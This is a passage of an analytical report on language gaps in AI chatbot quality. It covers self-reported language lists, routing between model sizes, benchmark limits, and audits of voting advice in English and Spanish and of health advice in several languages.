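| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 134 |
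| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 134 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 35 |

Llama 4 Maverick listed one language with one wording of the prompt and 183 with another. This is not very surprising, because a model generates such a list like any other text and does not look up its test results.

The lists can also be too short. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's list had only 18 languages, but in a long writing task the model used the requested language 89% of the time for class 0 languages, the best result of the five models. Llama 4 Maverick did so 70% of the time. In the highest-resource class, all five models almost always wrote in the requested language.

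Models that write in the right language can still write poorly. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested the models on stories, conversations, translation and programming in up to 203 languages. For some tasks the prompt told the models that they could decline, but they typically did so in less than 6% of cases and often gave bad translations or programs that did not work. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote valid Python 99.5% of the time, but only 85.5% of its programs passed the tests. A user of a poorly supported language would therefore usually get an answer with no warning that it might be wrong.

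The test itself causes some of these failures. Machine translation produced the non-English prompts, and its quality was lowest in classes 0 and 1. The language-identification software also recognised only 90% of genuine class 0 texts, so a score of 89% may be close to the maximum possible. GPT-5.4 denied that it could write Tagalog and then translated a Tagalog sentence correctly. But the question had called the language "Q34057", a catalogue code, so the denial is weak evidence about the model's ability in Tagalog. The evidence that the lists are unstable is stronger, because the instability appears before any translation or language identification.

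### Unequal access to a larger model

A good score for a company's best model helps users only if that model answers their questions. To save money, a company can use routing, where a small model handles most questions and only the difficult ones go to a larger model. The Claude figures suggest that routing mistakes would hurt Yoruba speakers more than Spanish speakers, since the cheaper models are much weaker in Yoruba.

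Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested routing, in which a small model passes some questions to a larger one, in Bangla, English, Hindi and Urdu. They measured the small model's confidence by the margin between the probabilities it gave its top two answers. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, for example, give a margin of 0.20. The system ranked questions in all four languages together and sent the half with the smallest margins to the larger model. The researchers tested three pairs of models on three tests each, for nine combinations.

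The share of questions that reached the larger model differed between languages by 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points. English had the lowest share in five of the nine combinations. On average, the larger model received 44% of the English questions and 51% to 53% of those in the other languages, probably because the small models were more confident in English.

This inequality partly compensated for the small models' weakness in the other languages. Accuracy was still highest in English, at 61.1%, and lowest in Urdu, at 47.9%. When the researchers gave each language an equal quota for the larger model, the gap widened slightly, as English rose to 62.5% and the others fell by between 0.3 and 0.6 points. Someone who cares about equal outcomes would therefore prefer the unequal quotas, although the difference is small.

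On the hardest test, which covered knowledge and reasoning, the small models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Of the fifth of answers in which they were most confident, 63% to 86% were wrong. For two of the three model pairs, routing by confidence was no better than choosing questions at random. Such a router could leave a user with a confident wrong answer that the larger model would have corrected. However, the larger models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the study included no conversations, so commercial systems may distribute questions differently.

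### What multiple-choice scores leave out

To answer a multiple-choice question in Yoruba, a model has to read Yoruba and choose a letter. It can reason in English and does not have to write any Yoruba. A multiple-choice exam would therefore not reveal a fault like the one Beibitkhan found in Aya Expanse, which often answered Kazakh questions in Kyrgyz.

Exam questions are also easier to process than many real messages because they are complete and use standard spelling, whereas users make typing errors, mix languages and leave out details. Anthropic advises developers to state the language they want and to submit text in its native script. A business can specify the language, but it cannot stop its customers typing Hindi in Latin letters. A conversation also requires the system to keep track of earlier messages, ask about missing details and sometimes change a booking, which exams do not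 test.

The questions may not suit the users either. Translated versions of MMLU start from an English exam, and Hossen and colleagues cite a finding that translated tests can preserve English-centred cultural assumptions. A model with a high score in Swahili may still not know how to renew an identity card in Tanzania. Mukherjee and colleagues also cite evidence that several models were probably trained on questions from multilingual tests. This would raise their scores, but its effect on the ratio to English is unclear because the English questions may have been in the training data too.

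A model that does well on one test does not always do well on another, which makes it less likely that good test scores will carry over to conversation. On the knowledge and comprehension tests in *DEPART*, differences between models accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. On the reasoning tests, those differences accounted for only 13%, and another 46% came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tests.

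Results in Korean differ widely between an exam and a conversation. All four current Claude models score at least 97% of their English level on Global-MMLU in Korean. In the simulated phone calls by Ray and colleagues, voice agents from other companies succeeded only 0.74 times as often in Korean as in English, partly because they mixed up callers' names. Some of the contrast may come from the difference in models, but the exam also doesn't test looking up a customer by name.

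## Audits of public chatbots on voting and health

Audits test more directly than exams whether a chatbot's written answer is complete enough to act on. Researchers ask a publicly available model a question a voter or patient might ask, repeat it in another language, and have people grade both answers against a reference, such as an election law or a medical guideline.

A comparison between languages is fair only if everything else stays the same. In 2024 Democracy Reporting International asked four chatbots ten questions in ten EU languages, but each language was paired with a different country's election. A worse answer could therefore come from the language or from voting rules that were harder to find. Grading is also hard to keep constant. Graders can see which language they are reading, and if different people grade each language, one strict grader's low scores can be mistaken for a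 language gap.

### Voting questions in English and Spanish

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on elections in ten US states. They did the study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims, such as one suggesting that non-citizens vote without getting caught. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish in June 2026, with web search on. This produced 2,400 answers, 1,800 of them to ordinary questions.

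For each ordinary question, the researchers first used official sources to write a reference answer that included deadlines, exceptions and recent changes in the law. A language model flagged possible errors in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts then classified each one as accurate and complete, incomplete, outdated or inaccurate. An incomplete answer gets the main point right, but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline, be turned away or have a ballot rejected.

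In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. This gap of 16 percentage points is 23% of the English score, and the ratio of Spanish to English is 0.77, far below absolute 0.95-equivalence. The study's summary imprecisely describes the gap as a decline of "16 percent", which would have left the Spanish score at about 60%. It also describes Spanish answers as 6 percent more likely to be outdated or inaccurate, but the share of such answers was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, which makes them 50% more likely.

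The table shows the share of each model's answers that were accurate and complete. The Spanish scores for Grok and Sonnet are the English scores minus the reported drops. De la Fuente and colleagues report Gemini's drop only as more than 20 points.

| Model | English | Spanish | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 82% | 0.92 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 0.85 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 0.78 |
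| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% | under 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 0.63 |
| Muse Spark | 61.3% | 38% | 0.62 |

Even GPT-5.5, the best model in both languages, scores below the 84.8% it would need in Spanish for a Spanish-to-English ratio of 0.95. However, its gap is 11 questions out of 150. If the English and Spanish questions are treated as separate samples, the 95% interval for its ratio is about 0.84 to 1.01, so the true ratio could be above the threshold. The overall gap is based on 900 answers per language and is much harder to attribute to chance.

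Chatbots that scored well in English did not always score well in Spanish. Gemini was about five points behind GPT-5.5 in English but at least 18 points behind in Spanish. An election office that compared the two only in English would have missed the larger gap in Spanish.

### What the Spanish answers left out

Incomplete answers accounted for about 64% of the decline, or roughly 10 of the 16 points. They made up about 17% of the English answers and 27% of the Spanish ones. Some left out a deadline or gave only part of the list of accepted identity documents. Others did not mention that a voter without identification can cast a provisional ballot, which officials count later if they find the voter eligible.

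The gap was especially wide on the question of whether a voter can vote by mail. Only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English, and Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer for only one of the ten states. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones or longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Some also contained literal translations that confused a polling place with a county election office.

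Omissions are easy to miss because nothing in the answer is false. A multiple-choice exam would rarely reveal them, since the options contain the details. A user who doesn't know a deadline exists also has no reason to ask about it.

An example from Utah suggests that the completeness of an answer depends heavily on the question. The state asks voters for a four-digit identification number on a mail ballot, but officials can check the signature if the number is missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers across the two languages mentioned the signature check. In answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. Follow-up questions might have completed many of these answers, but the audit did not include any.

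De la Fuente and colleagues argue that the gap is unlikely to close as models improve, because it comes mainly from omission and not from a lack of knowledge. This doesn't follow, because better models may also omit less, and GPT-5.5 already had a much smaller gap than most of the others. The cause of the omissions is uncertain. According to ISD (2026), de la Fuente has suggested that fewer sources are available in Spanish. The models cited a similar mix of government, news and other sources in both languages, but the Spanish sources could still be fewer or less detailed.

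Another possible cause is that the models did not always search. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the model probably gave these answers without looking anything up. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* describes a similar case from 2024. GPT-4o gave an outdated number of seats for the European Parliament in Italian and German, apparently without searching the web, but not in French or Spanish. If missing searches explain much of the gap, developers could narrow it fairly cheaply by making the system search whenever someone asks about voting, in any language.

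### Responses to false claims

The language gap nearly disappeared on the leading questions. The models refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, a ratio of 0.98. A language model did most of this grading and was 92% to 100% accurate on a sample checked by analysts, so grading errors could easily account for a two-point difference.

News organisations have fact-checked many of these claims for years, which probably made them easier to refute. The models did worse on claims that are harder to check. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina in either language. The scores may therefore be less similar for a new rumour in one county, especially if it spreads mainly in Spanish.

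The Spanish answers were also harder to verify, although they identified claims as false about as often as the English answers did. About 3% of the English answers to leading questions had no links to sources, compared with one in six of the Spanish answers. English answers directed the user to an official source 81% of the time, and Spanish answers 69%.

### How far the voting results apply

Each model answered each question only once, although its answers can vary. The scores for single models and states are therefore uncertain, but the overall gap is less affected. The graders could also have made errors, so analysts compared 300 answers side by side, choosing the questions on which the English and Spanish grades differed most. Correcting such answers is more likely to narrow a gap than to widen it, so the check makes the 16-point gap more credible.

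Voters may not have seen the same answers, because the researchers reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and election safeguards built into the consumer apps. They tested Muse Spark by hand in Meta's chatbot, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Companies may also have improved their products after June. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that ChatGPT would display voting information from Democracy Works, a non-profit, from the autumn.

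De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. In Pennsylvania, for example, a court changed the rule on undated mail ballots in 2025, and every model gave outdated advice about it in at least one of the two languages. Scores in other states may be higher, but it is hard to predict whether their language gaps would be larger or smaller, because states where the models did well in English could also have large gaps. Pennsylvania had the best English score, 82%, but scored 57% in Spanish. Minnesota had the widest gap, with 77% in English and 50% in Spanish.

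In an earlier test, in 2024, the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between journalists and academics, also found a gap, with wrong information in 52% of Spanish answers and 43% of English ones. Some models seemed to treat a question in Spanish as a question about another country. *Latino voters say they're being targeted by AI-generated ads in Spanish* (Salomon and Burke, 2024) reports that Claude answered a question about a category of voter in Arizona by referring the user to election authorities in a country "like Mexico and Venezuela". The 2026 test used different models, questions and grading rules, so comparing the two cannot show whether the gap has widened or narrowed.

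A chatbot's answers can vary with language even when there is no single right answer. The Open University of Catalonia's *Can AI decide how I vote?* describes a study in which its researchers asked five assistants 61 questions in Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque in January 2026. Each question asked which party to vote for, given a concern such as housing. Answers in Catalan named an average of 4.78 parties, against 3.82 in Spanish, and regional parties appeared more often in their own region's language. This may be helpful if most Basque speakers vote in the Basque Country. But two neighbours who ask in different languages could see different lists of parties, and an audit that only counts errors would not detect the difference.

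### Health questions

Audits of health advice have mostly found smaller gaps than the voting audit did. For *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 public chatbots 150 yes-or-no questions in May 2025, such as whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. Two bilingual clinical experts graded the answers without being told which chatbot wrote them. For *Evaluating Internet-Based AI Chatbots as Unregulated Digital Health Resources*, Bashah, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked five chatbots 130 questions about medical emergencies at the dentist. They asked each question in three languages and two wordings on seven days in March 2026, which produced 27,300 answers.

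Other audits were smaller but required fuller advice from the chatbots. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) wrote 23 questions from people with diabetes who wanted to fast, and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot on two days in March 2026. In *Large Language Models in Patient Health Communication for Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three cardiologists graded 750 answers to 25 questions about heart disease without knowing which model wrote each answer. In *Autism-Related Information on Websites and General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Nădășan, Păroiu and colleagues, 2026), two raters checked five chatbots against a list of 24 facts that parents should know.

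| Topic | Chatbots | Questions | Measure | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer health | 11 | 150 | Correct | 95.3% | Chinese 93.8% |
| Dental emergencies | 5 | 130 | Correct | 93.5% | Arabic 92.4%, Chinese 92.9% |
| Diabetes in Ramadan | 3 | 23 | Fully follows the guideline | 76.8% | Arabic 77.5% |
| Diabetes in Ramadan | 3 | 23 | Harmful or contradicts the guideline | 8.0% | Arabic 13.8% |
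| Heart disease | 3 | 25 | "Good" answer | 76% | Chinese 83% |
| Autism | 5 | 24 | Accuracy out of 10 | 8.3 | Romanian 8.0 |

The better results for Chinese on heart disease came entirely from Gemini, which gave good answers to 17 of the 25 questions in Chinese and 12 in English. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o did equally well in both languages. Gemini's advantage in Chinese may partly reflect the cut-off for a good answer, because its average accuracy was similar in the two languages (5.00 and 4.84 out of 6). The five-question difference could also be due to chance.

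None of the three models reliably recommended the treatment that current guidelines advise for heart disease, in either English or Chinese. They would still pass a test of absolute equivalence on that question, although patients in both languages would have received poor advice.

Some other audits found that chatbots did better in English. *Information Quality and Semantic Stability of AI Chatbot Responses* (Coşkun, Karaman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chatbots on questions about dentures, and experts rated the English answers higher than the Turkish ones. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* covers doses for older patients, and almost all the chatbots it tested scored higher in English than in German. German has a great deal of text online, so plentiful data does not guarantee equally good advice.

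### Why the audits disagree

The larger gap in the voting audit may be partly due to its subject. The deadline for correcting a signature on an Arizona ballot is local, changed recently and is probably explained in more detail in English. Whether cranberries prevent infections has the same answer everywhere, and sources in many languages discuss it.

The grading also differed. A yes-or-no answer can be correct and still omit something the user needs, so the scores for consumer health questions would not show omissions like those in Spanish voting advice. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right, but correcting for that lowers the Chinese ratio only from 0.98 to 0.97.

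Results can also depend on the prompt and the model. In Wu and colleagues' test, English led by 1.5 points when the chatbots received only the question. When the prompt told them to answer as a committee of experts, Chinese led by 0.4 points. In the dental audit, ChatGPT-5.2 scored 95.3% in Chinese and 92.1% in English, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8% in Chinese and 94.8% in English. Averaging the chatbots' scores made the gap between languages look smaller than it was for users of either one.

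Bashah and colleagues found the overall difference between languages statistically significant, but their test treated all 27,300 answers as independent. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one day will often get it wrong the next. Counting each question once per chatbot leaves 650 results per language, and a gap of 1.1 points between English and Arabic could then easily be due to chance. Each language also had a different grader, which could produce a gap of that size.

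A change of graders can badly distort a comparison between languages. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), two models answered 30 open-ended health questions in six languages. GPT-5.5 graded the English answers, while pairs of medical experts graded the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English, 0.54 in Yoruba and 0.68 in Swahili, so Swahili would pass absolute equivalence with a Swahili-to-English ratio of 1.56. This gap is much more likely to reflect stricter grading by GPT-5.5 than better medical advice from Gemini in Swahili.

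The age of the models also matters. The audits of consumer health, heart disease and autism tested chatbots from mid-2025, and companies have since replaced most of those chatbots. The dental and Ramadan audits collected their answers in March 2026, before the newest models came out. The dental audit also included an older model, DeepSeek-R1, which Wu and colleagues had tested in May 2025.

### Harmful answers and "no significant difference"

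Alomair and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of language on accuracy, completeness or safety. However, 19 of the 138 Arabic answers (13.8%) contained harmful advice or contradicted the guideline, compared with 11 of the 138 in English (8.0%). A wrong insulin dose while fasting can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

Part of the explanation is that the accuracy score averaged good and bad differences between the languages. It gave 2 points to an answer that fully followed the guideline, 1 to a partly correct one and 0 to a harmful or contradictory one. Arabic had more harmful answers than English, fewer partly correct ones (12 compared with 21) and about the same number of fully correct ones. The average scores were therefore close, at 1.64 in Arabic and 1.69 in English. Their ratio of 0.97 passes a threshold of 0.95, even though harmful answers were 1.7 times as common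 in Arabic.

The sample was also too small to show whether harmful answers were more common in Arabic. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points fewer harmful answers in Arabic to 13.1 points more, so the data are consistent with either no gap or a very serious one. If the true rates were 8.0% and 13.8%, a study would need about 450 answers per language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than three times as many as this one had.

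The study could not show that Arabic advice is safe enough, even in a non-inferiority test that allowed two extra harmful answers per hundred, because the interval reaches 13.1 extra harmful answers per hundred.

The study does not establish that Arabic advice is more dangerous. Harmful answers were more common in Arabic for Gemini (17.4% against 4.3%) and Copilot (13.0% against 4.3%), but less common for ChatGPT (10.9% against 15.2%). Arabic averaged slightly higher on the separate safety scale (2.91 out of 3 against 2.86), which is hard to reconcile with the count of harmful answers. The evaluator knew which chatbot had written each answer, and a third of the accuracy scores changed when the researchers repeated the questions two weeks later. A larger study with blinded graders is needed, preferably one that reports harmful answers separately.

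The autism audit gives even weaker support for equivalence, because it compared the languages using five chatbots, each asked once. On one broad question, the Romanian answers covered more of the checklist than the English ones (6.2 against 5.3 out of 10), but the English answers were slightly more accurate (6.0 against 5.6). Neither difference was significant, and the study was not designed to detect small differences.

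Wu and colleagues' results are better evidence of near-equality. If the 1,650 answers per language are independent, the interval for the ratio of Chinese to English runs from about 0.97 to 1.00, which would satisfy a non-inferiority test at 0.95. The true interval is wider, because 11 chatbots answered the same 150 questions and may have made the same mistakes. The results also cover only two languages, both with plenty of data.

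### Languages with less data

One of the few expert-graded audits in a language with much less text took place in Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers, who treat common illnesses in villages and refer harder cases. The workers recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Experts graded answers from five models and from local clinicians on 11 criteria, such as accuracy and missing information. They graded answers to 401 questions in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda.

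Meditron, a model specialised in medicine, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. The other four models scored on average 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English on a five-point scale. Their English average was about 4.44, so the ratio of Kinyarwanda to English scores is 0.97, or 0.96 after subtracting the minimum score of 1 from both averages. The gap is surprisingly small for models from 2024 and early 2025, and all four scored higher than the local clinicians in both languages. Kinyarwanda answers used 30% more tokens and cost about a quarter more, but still less than half a US cent each.

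This result warrants caution. The experts graded different questions in each language, so the Kinyarwanda set may have been easier or harder. An average can also hide a few dangerous answers, as the Ramadan audit shows. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which uses answers from the same project, reports that the researchers instructed the models in English even when the question and answer were in Kinyarwanda. A health worker using a public chatbot would probably write everything in Kinyarwanda and might get worse results. The researchers also trained the workers to include details such as the patient's age and symptoms, which many patients would leave out.

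Prompt language also mattered in a test of maternal health advice in Telugu. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (2026), experts preferred Gemini's Telugu answers when the prompt was in English, but ChatGPT did slightly better when the prompt was in Telugu. The advice to ask in English is therefore not reliable for every model.

*HealMed* (2026) is a benchmark of translated questions in nine languages, not an audit of a public service. Its results suggest that the choice of model matters most where data is scarce. On open-ended medical questions, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did about as well in lower-resource languages as in higher-resource ones, while all eight open and medically specialised models did worse. On multiple-choice questions and a test of logical inference, every model did worse in the lower-resource languages. When medical experts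 corrected the machine translations, scores rose in some languages and fell in others, so an audit that relies on unchecked translations could overstate or understate a gap.

### From a worse answer to a worse outcome

None of these studies measured what happened to users. States United's *AI and Elections* describes how a wrong answer could lead someone to miss a deadline, submit an incomplete application or go to the wrong polling place. These harms occur only if the mistake concerns a rule that applies to that voter and the voter acts on the answer without checking it. An answer that leaves out provisional ballots, for example, keeps someone from voting only if they arrive without identification and no poll worker mentions the option.

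The gap in harm can therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in answer quality. Suppose 10,000 voters ask a question in each language, and 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones are outdated or inaccurate. Those percentages come from the ISD audit, and the other figures here are invented. If one in 20 bad answers causes someone to lose their vote, 60 English speakers and 90 Spanish speakers lose theirs. If Spanish speakers have fewer other sources to check and their rate is one in ten, 180 of them lose their vote, three times the number of English speakers. If they trust chatbots less and their rate is one in 50, 36 do.

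The missing links in Spanish answers matter more to people who speak only Spanish than to bilingual users, who could look up the rule on an English website. Salomon and Burke cite an estimate that one in five eligible Latino voters in California speaks only Spanish.

The effect also depends on what people would have used instead. Nădășan and colleagues found that Romanian websites about autism were less complete than English ones (5.1 against 6.9 out of 10) and less accurate (6.1 against 6.9). Chatbots asked specific questions in Romanian scored 8.0 for accuracy, so a Romanian parent might be better informed by a chatbot than by a website. The comparison is uncertain because the researchers collected the websites in 2019, and many may have improved by the time they collected the chatbot answers in 2025. In Rwanda the alternative was a clinician's written reply, which experts rated lower than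 the models' answers. A chatbot that is worse in Kinyarwanda than in English can still improve care if health workers follow its good advice and recognise its bad advice.

Rutunda and colleagues acknowledge that workers might not follow the advice and say that field studies of patients' health are under way. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes planned research on whether AI tools help people take part in elections, alongside an audit of the tools' accuracy. Such studies would have to record the language each person used to measure the harm from a language gap. Otherwise, the results could show an average benefit to voters even if those who asked in Spanish were worse off.
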